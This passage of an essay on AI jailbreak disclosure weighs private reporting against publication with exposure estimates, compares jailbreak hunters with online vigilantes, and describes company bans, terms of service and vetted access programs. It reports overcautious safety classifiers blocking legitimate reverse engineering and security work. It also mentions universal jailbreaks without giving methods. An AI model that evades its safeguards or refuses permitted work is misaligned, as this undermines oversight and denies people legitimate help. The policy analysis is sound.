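Her argument is strongest for behavior that other models share. Blocking it hinders defenders but delays attackers only as long as it takes them to switch models. Her argument is weaker for attacks that only a Mythos-class model can carry out, because attackers then have no other model to switch to. The extra blocking is established, but she gives no estimate of how many flaws defenders have missed because of the new classifier, so the damage to security is still a prediction.

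Moussouris blames the export controls and the guardrails, not Amazon's researchers. The researchers had not published their method, so keeping a jailbreak private doesn't protect honest users from an overly broad fix. A jailbreak's severity matters more than whether it is published. Anthropic regarded the reported behavior as routine defensive work within its safety margin, yet blocked it while trying to get the government to lift the controls. With an agreed severity scale, the company might have been able to leave a minor jailbreak unblocked.

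### Weak reports

Every report takes time to check, including those that don't describe a real flaw. If one report in 20 describes a real flaw and each report takes an hour to assess, staff spend 20 hours for every flaw they confirm. An urgent report may also wait behind the others.

Software projects have already had trouble with poor bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the free data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of them, many written with AI. Talos's logs also showed many people using AI to hunt for bounties or vulnerabilities, which sped up both discovery and disclosure. AI can help people find real flaws, but it also makes it very easy to write a convincing report of an imaginary one.

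There is less evidence about jailbreak reports. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock, but did not say how many submissions were worthless. The automated reply that Barton-Cooper got from xAI shows that a serious report can go unanswered, but not that weak reports were the reason.

Clear rules about what counts as a flaw could help. Anthropic has since published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, so a tester can check whether a surprising answer is a flaw before reporting it.

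### The dispute over disclosure

Security researchers have argued for decades about what to do with a new flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Supporters say that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users deserve a chance to protect themselves, and that companies move faster when they are embarrassed. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed time or a fix. This gives the company time to work on a fix before the flaw is public, and the deadline keeps pressure on it to finish. Others would never publish a working method for exploiting the flaw, even after a fix.

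People who find software flaws still sometimes publish them before a patch is available. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (September 2026) reported that attack code was available for a Linux flaw while Ubuntu 26.04, a widely used version, had no patch. The flaw lets a program escape the container meant to isolate it and take full control of the machine. An administrator who read the news could at least stop running untrusted programs on Ubuntu until the patch arrived. People who might be attacked with a jailbroken model's help usually can't take a comparable precaution, so the argument that full disclosure lets people protect themselves is weaker for jailbreaks.

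Research on software flaws supports parts of both positions. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to study software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average, so users weren't safe while the flaws were undisclosed. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Because attackers already knew about all these flaws, the results can't show how often publication starts attacks that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

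How much harm publishing a flaw does depends partly on how often attackers find the same flaw independently. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 secret software exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. If that rate is typical, most secret flaws stay secret long enough for a company to fix them.

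### When publication is the better choice

Suppose a company takes 90 days to fix a flaw that someone reports privately, and there is a 10% chance that attackers already have it. The expected exposure is 9 days, which averages a 90% chance of no exposure with a 10% chance that attackers can use the flaw for the full 90 days.

If the tester publishes instead, every attacker can get the flaw, but the company hurries.

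| Choice | Chance that attackers have the flaw | Days until the fix | Expected exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private report | 10% | 90 | 9 days |
| Publication, quick fix | 100% | 5 | 5 days |
| Publication, slow fix | 100% | 30 | 30 days |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers already have the flaw, and the company would take 90 days to fix it without publication. Publishing the flaw and keeping it private are then equally good if publication makes the fix ten times faster, cutting it to 9 days. Publication is better if the company can produce a fix in 5 days, and worse if it needs 30.

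Arora and colleagues measured a much smaller speed-up. If publication made the fix two and a half times faster, the fix would take 36 days instead of 90, and reporting privately would be far better. Publishing would be better only if attackers were more than 40% likely to have the flaw already.

The table also counts every day of exposure as equally harmful, although a publicly known flaw is usually more dangerous than one known to a single group. If a day of public exposure is twice as harmful, the quick fix counts as 10 days of exposure instead of 5, and the private report does less harm in both cases.

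The best argument for publishing is that some companies ignore private reports. If the company would otherwise leave the flaw open for a year, the expected exposure from a private report rises to 36.5 days, so publishing is better even if the fix then takes 30 days. A publication deadline is meant to prevent such delays. Amazon's private report led to a fix in under three weeks, but Amazon had the US government's support, which few testers have.

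### Why jailbreaks fit the calculation badly

The calculation assumes that a fix closes the flaw, which may never be true of a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty line of code. To fix a jailbreak, a company usually has to train a model or classifier to recognize a kind of request, and somebody can then look for a version it doesn't recognize.

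According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but this couldn't rule out similar ones.

Partial fixes are still worth making. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested, but that doing so had become much harder. FAR.AI's cost estimates measure this difficulty better than a count of days. If a fix raises the price of a jailbreak from $100 to $10,000, the flaw is in some sense still open, but most criminals will go elsewhere. Publishing the new jailbreak would bring the price back to almost nothing until the company found another partial fix.

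Jailbreaks may also work on several companies' models. Suppose a tester publishes one that works on three models, and the companies fix it in 5, 30 and 90 days. Attackers need only one vulnerable model, so if the three are about equally capable, the public is exposed for 90 days and the first company's quick fix achieves very little. Reporting the jailbreak privately to all three companies would avoid this, but testers often lack a way to do so.

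The problem is worse still for downloadable models, because the developer can't change the copies people already have. The nearest comparison is a hardware flaw. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) describes one that researchers published in June. The flaw is in the chips of some iPhones that still run Apple's latest software, so a software update can't remove it. Owners can eventually replace their phones, but someone with an easily jailbroken downloadable model would have no reason to delete it.

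In other respects, the case for publication is stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. When a company fixes a model that it runs on its own servers, the fix reaches every user at once, whereas a software patch protects only people who install it. Attackers are also more likely to have a jailbreak already, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, while finding a serious software flaw usually takes expertise. Both Pliny and d4rm3an claimed to have broken Fable 5 within days of its release. If there is a 50% chance that attackers already have a jailbreak, a private report with a 90-day fix leaves an expected exposure of 45 days, compared with 30 days for publication with a 30-day fix. There is no good estimate of the real probability.

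### Keeping a jailbreak secret

Pliny is known for posting jailbreaks in public, but in July 2026 they reportedly withheld one that they claimed was universal.

Withholding the method from the public makes sense if no complete fix is possible. If a model will stay in use for another year and there is a 10% chance that attackers already have the jailbreak, the expected exposure is 36.5 days with secrecy, compared with 365 days with publication. The case for secrecy is stronger if the jailbreak works on a well-protected model, since others might have to spend thousands of dollars to find it themselves.

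Keeping the flaw from the developer as well is much harder to justify. If the developer could have fixed it in 90 days, complete silence raises the expected exposure from 9 days to 36.5. Even if a full fix is impossible, the developer might make the jailbreak harder to use or check its logs for people already using it. A tester might still stay silent for fear of losing their account, or because they expect a fix that would block honest users.

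A tester who announces a jailbreak but withholds it also gets attention for a claim that nobody else can check. An independent reviewer could check the jailbreak in confidence and publish only whether it works. If it does, other people would still learn that a universal jailbreak exists and is worth looking for, though most jailbreak hunters would look for one anyway.

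## What research on digital vigilantism shows

Someone who investigates a company without permission and announces the results to thousands of followers has something in common with a vigilante. Criminologists have studied vigilantes for decades, and more recently many have turned to digital vigilantism, in which citizens retaliate together online against conduct that offends them, often by exposing the person responsible. Much of this research is about groups whose members pose as children to catch adults seeking sex with minors. Jailbreaking a chatbot is far milder, but the research shows what can happen when people investigate on their own authority in front of an audience.

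### Definitions of vigilantism

The most widely cited definition, according to MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, comes from the criminologist Les Johnston. In 1996, Johnston listed six features that he considered necessary:

1. The participants plan what they do.
2. They are private citizens who take part voluntarily.
3. They act as "autonomous" citizens, without the state's support, and form a kind of social movement.
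4. They use force or threaten to use it.
5. They are responding to a breach of established norms, which may be real, possible or only alleged.
6. They aim to control crime or other misconduct by assuring people that they will be safe.

Johnston deliberately defined vigilantism without requiring that vigilantes break the law or punish anyone, though many people would expect both requirements. A patrol that threatens strangers to deter burglars could qualify even if it never catches a burglar.

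Daniel Trottier adapted the idea to the internet in 2017. *Introducing digital vigilantism*, the opening essay of a 2020 journal issue on the subject, quotes his definition, in which people who are "collectively offended" by what other citizens have done retaliate together through digital media. The offense can be as small as bad parking. Trottier called their method the weaponization of visibility. They publish the target's name, face, employer or home address, and the target is harmed by the attention that follows. He described this attention as unwanted, intense and enduring, since it can reach millions of people within days and still dominate search results for the target's name long afterwards. Trottier thought that Johnston's features mostly still applied online, but that exposure had become the main weapon and could encourage physical violence by others.

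MacDonald also doubts that force has to be physical, because economic harm can be just as damaging. The political scientist Regina Bateson goes further, leaving violence out of her 2021 definition of vigilantism as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". MacDonald thinks this would probably cover even someone who tracks a neighbor's parking violations or protests outside the offices of a badly behaved corporation. His own paper concentrates on covert violence by individuals and small groups, and sets aside borderline cases such as doxing, the publication of someone's private details.

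*Digital Media, Denunciation and Shaming* (2025), by Trottier, Huang and Gabdulhakov, separates three activities that older definitions combine. Scrutiny is watching what someone does, denunciation is announcing their misdeed, and shaming is a crowd degrading the person. Drawing on 96 interviews, Trottier and his colleagues call the whole process the court of public opinion. It has no presumption of innocence, the punishment is often out of proportion, and the target may be unable to recover their reputation. An independent tester usually scrutinizes and denounces, and can stop before shaming.

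### How child-abuser hunters work

In a typical sting, a volunteer poses as a child on a social media or dating app and saves the messages that adults send. When an adult has written enough to suggest a crime, the group sets up a meeting. Several members then confront the person, often on a livestream, and call the police.

Mark de Rond, a Cambridge professor who spent three years with one British team, reports that more than 150 British teams carried out 1,148 confrontations in 2021. In the United States, a Washington Post analysis, republished by Anchorage Daily News as *How vigilante predator catchers are infiltrating the criminal justice system* (2022), found at least 160 groups active over three years. A YouTube channel that tracks the groups had counted more than 920 amateur stings by September of that year. Both American figures rely on what groups post, so they miss groups that don't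 post.

British courts have often used the groups' evidence. Purshouse (2020), in *‘Paedophile Hunters’, Criminal Procedure, and Fundamental Human Rights*, cites BBC data showing that this evidence supported 150 of 302 prosecutions in 2017 for meeting a child following sexual grooming. The figure counts prosecutions, not convictions, and covers a single offense, one that a sting is designed to produce. It doesn't show that hunters are behind half of all child-abuse cases, though people often repeat it as if it did. Someone the child already knows commits the vast majority of child sexual abuse, and a decoy on a dating app won't catch abuse by a relative.

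The use of hunters' evidence varies by place. In 2020, Essex Police made 94 arrests for online sexual offenses relating to children but brought only one charge based on hunters' evidence, according to the Gazette, a local newspaper. But the practice continues, and IBTimes UK's *Indian Man Who Tried To Marry 13-Year-Old Decoy Set up by Vigilantes* (2026) reports that a man caught by a hunter group's decoy was sentenced to three years and ten months that August.

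American groups' own records suggest that most stings don't lead to an arrest. By 2022, Predator Catchers Indianapolis had carried out more than 300 stings, which led to nearly 50 arrests, or about one for every six stings. Another group, POPSquad, had recorded more than 130 stings, and NBC News verified its involvement in 14 arrests, or about one for every nine. Some of the other targets may still have been guilty, since some prosecutors refuse such cases. But if the Indianapolis group livestreamed all its stings, it publicly shamed about six people for every one the police arrested.

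The public likes the results more than the methods. In a 2017 YouGov survey of 3,405 British adults, 58% thought it would be worthwhile for police to work with paedophile hunters if this caught more offenders. *The rise of paedophile hunters* (Tippett, 2022) surveyed 102 people in early 2021. About 79% agreed that citizens policing the internet would make it safer for children, and the same share agreed that public displays of justice are dangerous in the hands of ordinary citizens. Tippett recruited people through social media and had them pass the survey on, and many of the youngest respondents were criminology students at her university, so the percentages don't describe Britain as a whole. Still, the answers suggest that many people like the investigation but worry about the public punishment.

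### What goes wrong

Nobody knows how often predator hunters accuse the wrong person. *Citizen-led digital policing and democratic norms* (Hadjimatheou, 2021) studied British groups' websites and videos and found that they advertised their conviction rates, often as "100%", but that none recorded how many stings had failed to produce a conviction. Some mistakes do become public, such as a sting on an innocent couple described in a 2019 BBC report that Purshouse cites. In Massachusetts, five university students pleaded not guilty to kidnapping and conspiracy charges after students allegedly tricked a man into visiting their campus, falsely called him a pedophile and attacked him. Mahoning Matters reported that students had cited predator-catching videos on TikTok as their inspiration.

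Violence appears to be much more common in the United States than in Britain, where Hadjimatheou considered it rare. The New York Times' *Online 'pedophile hunters' are growing more violent* (2025) analyzed hundreds of videos and social media posts. According to The Week's *The violent turn 'pedophile hunters' have taken in the US*, the newspaper found more than 170 violent attacks since 2023. At least 22 groups or individuals had used violence, while 40 others made similar videos without it. Only seven of the 22 appeared to have faced criminal charges. The newspaper could count only the attacks it found online, so the total could be higher. Violent hunters may also be overrepresented, because violent videos attract viewers and reporters.

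British groups have also caused serious injuries and deaths. Tippett describes an assault for which the group Wolfpack Hunters received a two-year ban on stings. She also describes the killing of Darren Kelly, whom a copycat gang of teenagers had lured to a meeting. Kelly believed he was meeting a woman, not a child.

Several targets have killed themselves. Tippett quotes a press report that at least eight men in Britain did so in 2019 after hunters labelled them child sex offenders on social media. Hadjimatheou also reports at least eight British suicides, but as a total rather than for one year, so the annual rate is uncertain. Neither figure shows how many of these men would have survived a quiet police arrest. Police can at least assess the risk beforehand and avoid broadcasting the arrest, while many hunters do neither. The co-founder of one violent American group wrote, "We count bodies,"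 and boasted on Instagram that it had caused more suicides among its targets than any other group.

Police also complain that stings spoil their investigations. A suspect already under surveillance may learn of it from the hunters and destroy evidence. In Missouri, police arrested the leader of Predator Poachers after a sting interfered with an official operation, according to the trade website Police1. Officials have given examples but no count of spoiled investigations, and a count may be impossible to establish. Jeff Cuthbert, then the police and crime commissioner for Gwent in Wales, acknowledged that hunters had contributed to many convictions. But he said nobody knew how many offenders had escaped because a sting "[had] not been done properly", as The Week's *Paedophile hunters* reported.

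Hunters also do less obvious harm by changing which cases the police work on. Officers told Hadjimatheou that they give priority to offenders who have physical access to children. Hunters catch whoever falls for the decoy, whom one officer called "the low hanging fruit". Once a group has livestreamed a suspect, the police can hardly ignore the case, even if they consider others more urgent.

### How police and courts responded

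In Britain, the police have officially discouraged paedophile hunters while continuing to use their evidence. Under national guidance in 2017, forces shouldn't encourage the groups and could prosecute them for any offenses they committed. But that year Simon Bailey, the national police lead for child protection, said police might consider working with some of them. In 2018, the police chiefs' national council held that hunters brought "no positive advantage to policing", according to *Paedophile Hunters* (Frampton, 2021). The same year, Nottinghamshire Police announced that it was working with 15 groups. By 2019, Bailey was saying that hunters had led to convictions but also to blackmail, violence and suicide, and that they were acting for "Facebook likes".

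The courts were more welcoming. In 2017, two men caught by a group called Dark Justice argued that its methods damaged the integrity of the courts, but the judge ruled that no law required such groups to work under official controls. In 2020, Britain's Supreme Court rejected a convicted man's argument that a sting had violated his right to privacy.

American officials disagree about whether to accept hunters' cases, even within one state. In Indiana, the prosecutor of Delaware County refused them, but the prosecutor of nearby Hendricks County accepted them. Experienced groups then told their targets to meet them in counties where prosecutors would accept their cases. A state police captain told the Post that there was "a whole lot of behind-the-scenes condoning". The problem was still unresolved in late 2026, when Watford (2026) reported in *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple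 with the risks* that law enforcement officials had warned that the groups' tactics could jeopardize investigations and public safety.

Hadjimatheou and Purshouse draw different lessons from this history. Hadjimatheou wants police to distinguish between groups, encouraging careful ones through training or certification and discouraging the rest. She found that some groups already trained new members, waited for a conviction before naming anyone and criticized other groups for poor evidence. She thinks refusing all groups gives careless ones no reason to improve. Purshouse argues that the law doesn't adequately protect suspects, and that liberal democracies shouldn't permit hunting without narrower rules and stronger enforcement.

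The evidence is inconclusive. Hadjimatheou reports that one group stopped livestreaming and using decoys on adult dating sites because it feared prosecution. So threats can work, at least on a group that cares about staying within the law. She also notes that the effect of cooperation is hard to assess because few police forces have tried it openly.

### Johnston's features applied to AI testers

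We can compare Johnston's features with three kinds of activity. The first is public jailbreak hunting like Pliny's. The second is investigation by nonprofits, such as AI Forensics counting Grok's images or the Institute for Strategic Dialogue checking answers about voting. The third is hypothetical. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, and angry users identify the engineers who worked on its safeguards, post their photos and urge people to contact them at home.

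| Johnston's feature | Jailbreak hunter | Nonprofit investigator | Campaign against named staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Usually, though a hobbyist may do it on impulse | Yes, often months of preparation | Some, but a single post can start it |
| Private citizens acting voluntarily | Yes, except when working under contract | Yes, though many are paid employees | Yes |
| Autonomous citizens in a social movement | In communities such as BT6, but not when acting alone | Often, as part of wider campaigns on technology | Yes, if they coordinate |
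| Force or threats | No | No | Only if someone threatens the engineers |
| Response to a breach of norms | Sometimes, but the hunter also breaks the company's rules | Yes, such as false voting information or sexualized images of children | Yes, the harm to the teenager |
| Assurance of safety | Sometimes | Yes, by trying to protect voters or victims | Perhaps, by deterring other engineers |

Jailbreak hunters and nonprofit investigators are not vigilantes by Johnston's definition, because neither uses or threatens force. The campaign against the engineers becomes vigilantism once its members make threats. By Trottier's definition, it becomes vigilantism earlier, when people retaliate together by exposing the engineers.

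Without force, Johnston's list fits nonprofit investigators better than Pliny, because they have the other five features, even though they are more cautious. AI Forensics passed its most worrying images to French regulators, which is roughly what British police say they want from citizens. Johnston's other features mostly describe organized people who care about rules, and force is what separates a vigilante from a campaigner. A definition that drops force needs another way to tell the two apart, such as whether the target is a private person.

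Pliny fits the fifth and sixth features poorly for a different reason. A vigilante enforces a rule that someone else has broken, while a jailbreak hunter breaks a company's rule and may do so to show that the company can't keep its safety promises, or because they think the rule shouldn't exist. Pliny has given both reasons. People who hunt child abusers disagree about methods, but they don't want to abolish the laws against child abuse.

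### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference between digital vigilantism and jailbreak hunting is the target. Trottier and colleagues observe that online denunciation mainly targets individuals, not organizations or brands. An AI company has lawyers, a press office and the complete logs. When Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic could review the examples before answering. A man surrounded by strangers with cameras outside a supermarket has to answer immediately, possibly in front of thousands of viewers. The difference is smaller when one person built the product alone, because criticism of it falls on that person.

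Tests of a chatbot are also easier to repeat than a sting, which nobody can run again on the same man under the same conditions. Someone who doubts ISD's finding about Arizona's deadline can ask a chatbot the same question and look up the law, although the model may have changed in the meantime.

Entrapment also matters much less in red-teaming. It is unfair to punish a man for something he would never have done if a decoy hadn't talked him into it. Red-teamers try to provoke bad behavior on purpose, but a product that produces it has a weakness regardless of who provoked it. The closest equivalent to an entrapment claim is OpenAI's complaint that NPR designed its test to get a particular response. That is a good reason not to use NPR's results to estimate what ordinary voters see, but it doesn't make it unfair to test ChatGPT this way.

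Official approval also means something different in AI testing. Smallridge, Wagner and Crowl (2016), in *Understanding Cyber-Vigilantism*, based their definition of online vigilantism on Johnston's. According to Tippett, they argue that groups are no longer vigilantes once law enforcement legitimizes their actions. For hunters of child abusers, the police make that decision, and they are separate from the suspect. But an AI tester's authorization comes from the developer, which owns the product under investigation. Under the same rule, a company could turn its critics into vigilantes by refusing them permission. Approval from a regulator or an independent body would be closer to police approval.

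### What carries over

Audiences reward hunters for the parts of their work that do the most harm. Predator Catchers Indianapolis earned about $2,000 a month from donations and YouTube memberships. De Rond found that nearly all the teams he encountered cared about viewing figures, and one hunter told him proudly that two stings in one weekend had drawn audiences of 200,000 and 250,000. De Rond concluded that the teams knew they could give their evidence to the police, hide the suspect's face or wait for a conviction before posting, but wanted the live confrontation for its own sake, and that some hardly cared whether a conviction followed.

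Independent testers face a similar temptation. A jailbreak posted on the day a model comes out gets more attention than the same jailbreak reported privately, and an alarming screenshot spreads further than a table of success rates. This doesn't show that Pliny or anyone else cares only about attention. Many hunters of child abusers are survivors of abuse who sincerely want to protect children, and they still choose to livestream. A tester with sincere motives may likewise choose the more harmful way to publish.

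Hunters also set their own standards of proof. At a 2022 trial in Indiana, the founder of Predator Catchers Indianapolis testified that he had followed the group's rules, which he had helped write. The rules barred members from starting a conversation or being the first to mention sex or propose a meeting. But the dating app had deleted his decoy's account before he saved the first messages, so prosecutors couldn't prove who had written first. In the messages he did save, the decoy restarted the chat whenever the man stopped replying, and asked more than a dozen times what else he wanted to do with "her".

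MacDonald adds that a vigilante can be sure who the culprit is without knowing what offence they committed. The vigilante may know who killed someone but not whether it was murder or manslaughter, which depends on facts that few non-experts would think to check. Similarly, a tester can be certain that Fable 5 produced an answer without knowing whether the answer would help an attacker. Hadjimatheou's finding that hunters publish their successes but not their failed stings would also describe many jailbreak hunters.

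The objections to punishment by publicity apply only partly to AI testing. Digital vigilantes punish suspects before any court has heard the case, and a later acquittal doesn't remove the video. Bad publicity for a company is much easier to defend, since it is one of the few ways outsiders can influence a powerful business, and the company can fix the product and invite people to test it again. The danger increases when publicity targets the people who made the product. An engineer probably didn't decide when to release the model, can't speak for the company and has no press office. A company's leaders make public decisions and can reasonably expect to be criticized by name, but that doesn't justify publishing their home addresses.

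Vigilantes usually say they act because the authorities won't. MacDonald lists several reasons why officials might fail to act, including corruption, incompetence and too much work, and hunters have good evidence for the last. A national inquiry reported in 2018 that referrals of online child sexual abuse to London's Metropolitan Police had risen by 700% since 2014, and the police admitted they couldn't cope. Independent testers can point to similar failures, such as the automated reply Barton-Cooper got from xAI when he reported a dangerous jailbreak.

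But MacDonald's list also includes officials who have looked at a problem and decided that something else is more urgent. To outsiders, this can look the same as neglect. A company that ignores a report may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the jailbreak is trivial. A tester who then publishes the jailbreak to force a fix could pull staff away from a more dangerous flaw, much as hunters pull police away from offenders with access to children. Companies could prevent some of this by telling testers why they have decided not to act.

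Police inaction is also a better excuse for investigating than for punishing. If the police are too busy to look for offenders online, volunteers might fill the gap by collecting evidence, but they don't need to show a suspect's face to 200,000 people to do that.

### Who gets called a vigilante

One objection to comparing unauthorized testers with vigilantes is that "vigilante" is a convenient insult. *Introducing digital vigilantism* warns that the word is politically loaded and affects whether people see a group as legitimate. A company that called ISD's researchers vigilantes could shift attention from its chatbot's wrong answers to whether the researchers had the right to ask the questions. An accusation of hacking, like the one OpenAI made against The New York Times, can have the same effect.

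This reply is largely right about nonprofit investigators and academics, who use no force and rarely target private people. Bateson's definition shows how easily the word "vigilante" can be applied to them anyway. If investigating an offense without official authority is enough to make someone a vigilante, most investigative journalists are vigilantes too.

Still, people who reject the label "vigilante" have their own interests to protect. Cleveland Scene reported that the vast majority of American predator hunters despise the word and prefer terms such as "informed citizen". Dark Justice calls its members "concerned citizens", and Wolfpack Hunters described itself as a "community response" to grooming, although a court had punished it for assault. A tester's claim that jailbreaks are a public service is no better evidence of how that tester behaves.

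Hadjimatheou thinks it matters less whether hunters are vigilantes or civilian police than whether their methods are effective, fair and transparent. The same approach works for AI testers. AI Forensics explained how it had sampled Grok's images, and it reported suspected illegal ones to the authorities. The imagined campaign would publish engineers' photos and send strangers to their homes. People can judge these two activities without agreeing on what to call them. Likewise, the Arizona deadline the chatbots gave was wrong whether or not ISD's researchers are called vigilantes.

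## Bans, vetted access and bounties as private policing

When an AI company closes an account for breaking its rules, it has written the rule, detected the breach, judged it and carried out the punishment, all without the police or a court. Criminologists call this private policing, meaning that companies or citizens, instead of the state, detect, control and punish rule-breaking.

Independent testers also police AI companies. AI Forensics counted the images Grok was producing, and publishing the count was a kind of punishment. Testers and companies watch each other, but they have very different powers. A tester can embarrass a company, while the company can take away the account the tester needs for testing.

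### What researchers learned from guards

In *Private Security: Implications for Social Control* (1983), the criminologists Clifford Shearing and Philip Stenning linked the growth of private security to privately owned places that are open to the public, such as shopping malls. Guards there serve whoever pays them. A store owner mainly wants to stop losses, and prosecuting thieves is only one way to do that, and often an expensive one. An employer who catches an employee stealing may fire them without calling the police. That can be quicker and kinder than a trial, but nobody outside the company can check whether the employee did it.

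Shearing and Stenning gave a milder example in *From the Panopticon to Disney World*. Shearing's daughter had a blister and took off her shoes at the theme park. A guard told them that visitors had to wear shoes for their own safety. They answered that she would be safer barefoot. The guard replied that safety on Disney property was for Disney to decide, and that he would have to escort them out if she didn't comply.

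Longpre and colleagues point out that the leading models require an account, unlike search engines, and that their answers aren't public, unlike many social media posts. A chatbot's developer, like the owner of a theme park, therefore controls who gets in and sees much more of what happens than anyone else.

Les Johnston argued in *The Rebirth of Private Policing* (1992) that public and private policing overlap too much to separate neatly. In the shutdown of Fable 5, for example, a private company's test led to a government order. Ian Loader and Neil Walker, in *Civilizing Security* (2007), accept that many bodies will do policing but worry that a market in security mostly serves people who can pay. They want the state to keep final responsibility for everyone's security, an arrangement they call "anchored pluralism".

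Stenning later argued, in *Powers and Accountability of Private Police* (2000), that private police face several checks, including lawsuits, labor law and clients who can cancel a contract. But a client is likely to cancel over poor service, not over unfair treatment of a stranger. A banned tester is also a customer of the AI company, but one with a $20 subscription has little bargaining power.

These findings come from studies of guards, not software companies, so they are only a guide. If AI companies behave the same way, they are likely to enforce their rules most strictly where their own money or reputation is at risk, and outsiders are likely to have trouble finding out what happened.

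### Terms of service

Each AI company writes its own terms, and users must accept them to use its product. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. At least six of the seven companies prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as jailbreaking, and could close an account without giving a reason.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in detail how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they blocked something. The researchers found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. No company did all three. A banned OpenAI user, for example, could appeal but might have to guess what they had done wrong.

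Some companies wrote terms that openly protected their own interests. After research into whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images, the company added penalties to its terms for users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Meta's Llama 2 license ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Users who tried to prove that either model copied protected work therefore risked a penalty.

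Cohere was more welcoming and allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any harmful output immediately and used that output only to document the test responsibly. This shows that a company can forbid misuse without forbidding red-teaming, although Cohere's models had far fewer users than ChatGPT. OpenAI's position was less clear. It did not answer when Longpre's team emailed to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research.

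The comparison is almost three years old. Some of the companies have since added programs for outsiders, but the basic prohibition hasn't disappeared. Grok's usage policy, for example, still bans jailbreaking, as SiliconANGLE reported.

### Flags and bans

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't read every conversation, so software flags suspicious ones. In October 2026, a security researcher who posts as log4j lost an OpenAI account after using Codex, the company's coding agent, to reverse-engineer Samsung TVs, which means taking them apart to learn how they work. OpenAI gave "cyber abuse" as the reason for the ban, according to *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media. Other people who had asked Codex to reverse-engineer hardware, or even their own code, reported warnings and restricted accounts.

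log4j was testing a television, not an AI model, so OpenAI wasn't punishing a critic. Still, the case shows what can happen to a good-faith researcher when a company's safeguards mistake them for a criminal.

Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that nothing prohibited reverse engineering with Codex. Puri (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, also reported that OpenAI called them accidental. Gogineni blamed "difficult decision boundaries". The software has to distinguish someone studying their own TV from someone preparing to attack other people's, even though both may type nearly the same requests.

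Even a very accurate system for detecting criminals would flag many honest users. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and the system wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000, it will flag about ten honest users for every criminal it catches. Whether those ten lose their accounts depends on who reviews the flags and how appeals work.

log4j got the account back. According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the ban notice arrived on October 23, two days after log4j had published the TV work. It also cut off about $500 in credit. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or say whether the policy had changed.

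Koebler thinks big AI companies are using the restrictions to protect other big companies from customers who want control of their own devices. OpenAI's apology is evidence against that, at least for log4j's ban, because a company protecting Samsung would have had no reason to reverse the ban. An overcautious filter is a simpler explanation. But the public knows about the apology only because log4j posted it, and Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, had already become involved in the wider dispute. Someone without an audience might have waited longer or never gotten the account back.

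Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, told Koebler's publication or posted online that safety checks had stopped their reverse engineering as well. They couldn't have learned from Anthropic's published rules whether this was a mistake. Anthropic lists reverse-engineering malware among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers aren't meant to block, but doesn't mention reverse-engineering a television.

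Midjourney's repeated suspensions of Reid Southen fit the research on private guards much better, because his evidence of copied images could have cost the company a great deal in court. Longpre and colleagues report that such suspensions, which came without refunds, quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses also made it hard to open a new account.

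The same researchers also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to keep the people involved anonymous. As a result, nobody else can check whether the companies had good reasons. Testers who fear losing access also have a reason to settle disputes quietly.

### Vetted access

A company can also vet users in advance and give trusted ones more freedom. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and bug bounty work, although security professionals do both every day. Anthropic says whether this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization, which a classifier can't determine from the request alone.

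Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards.

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
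| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

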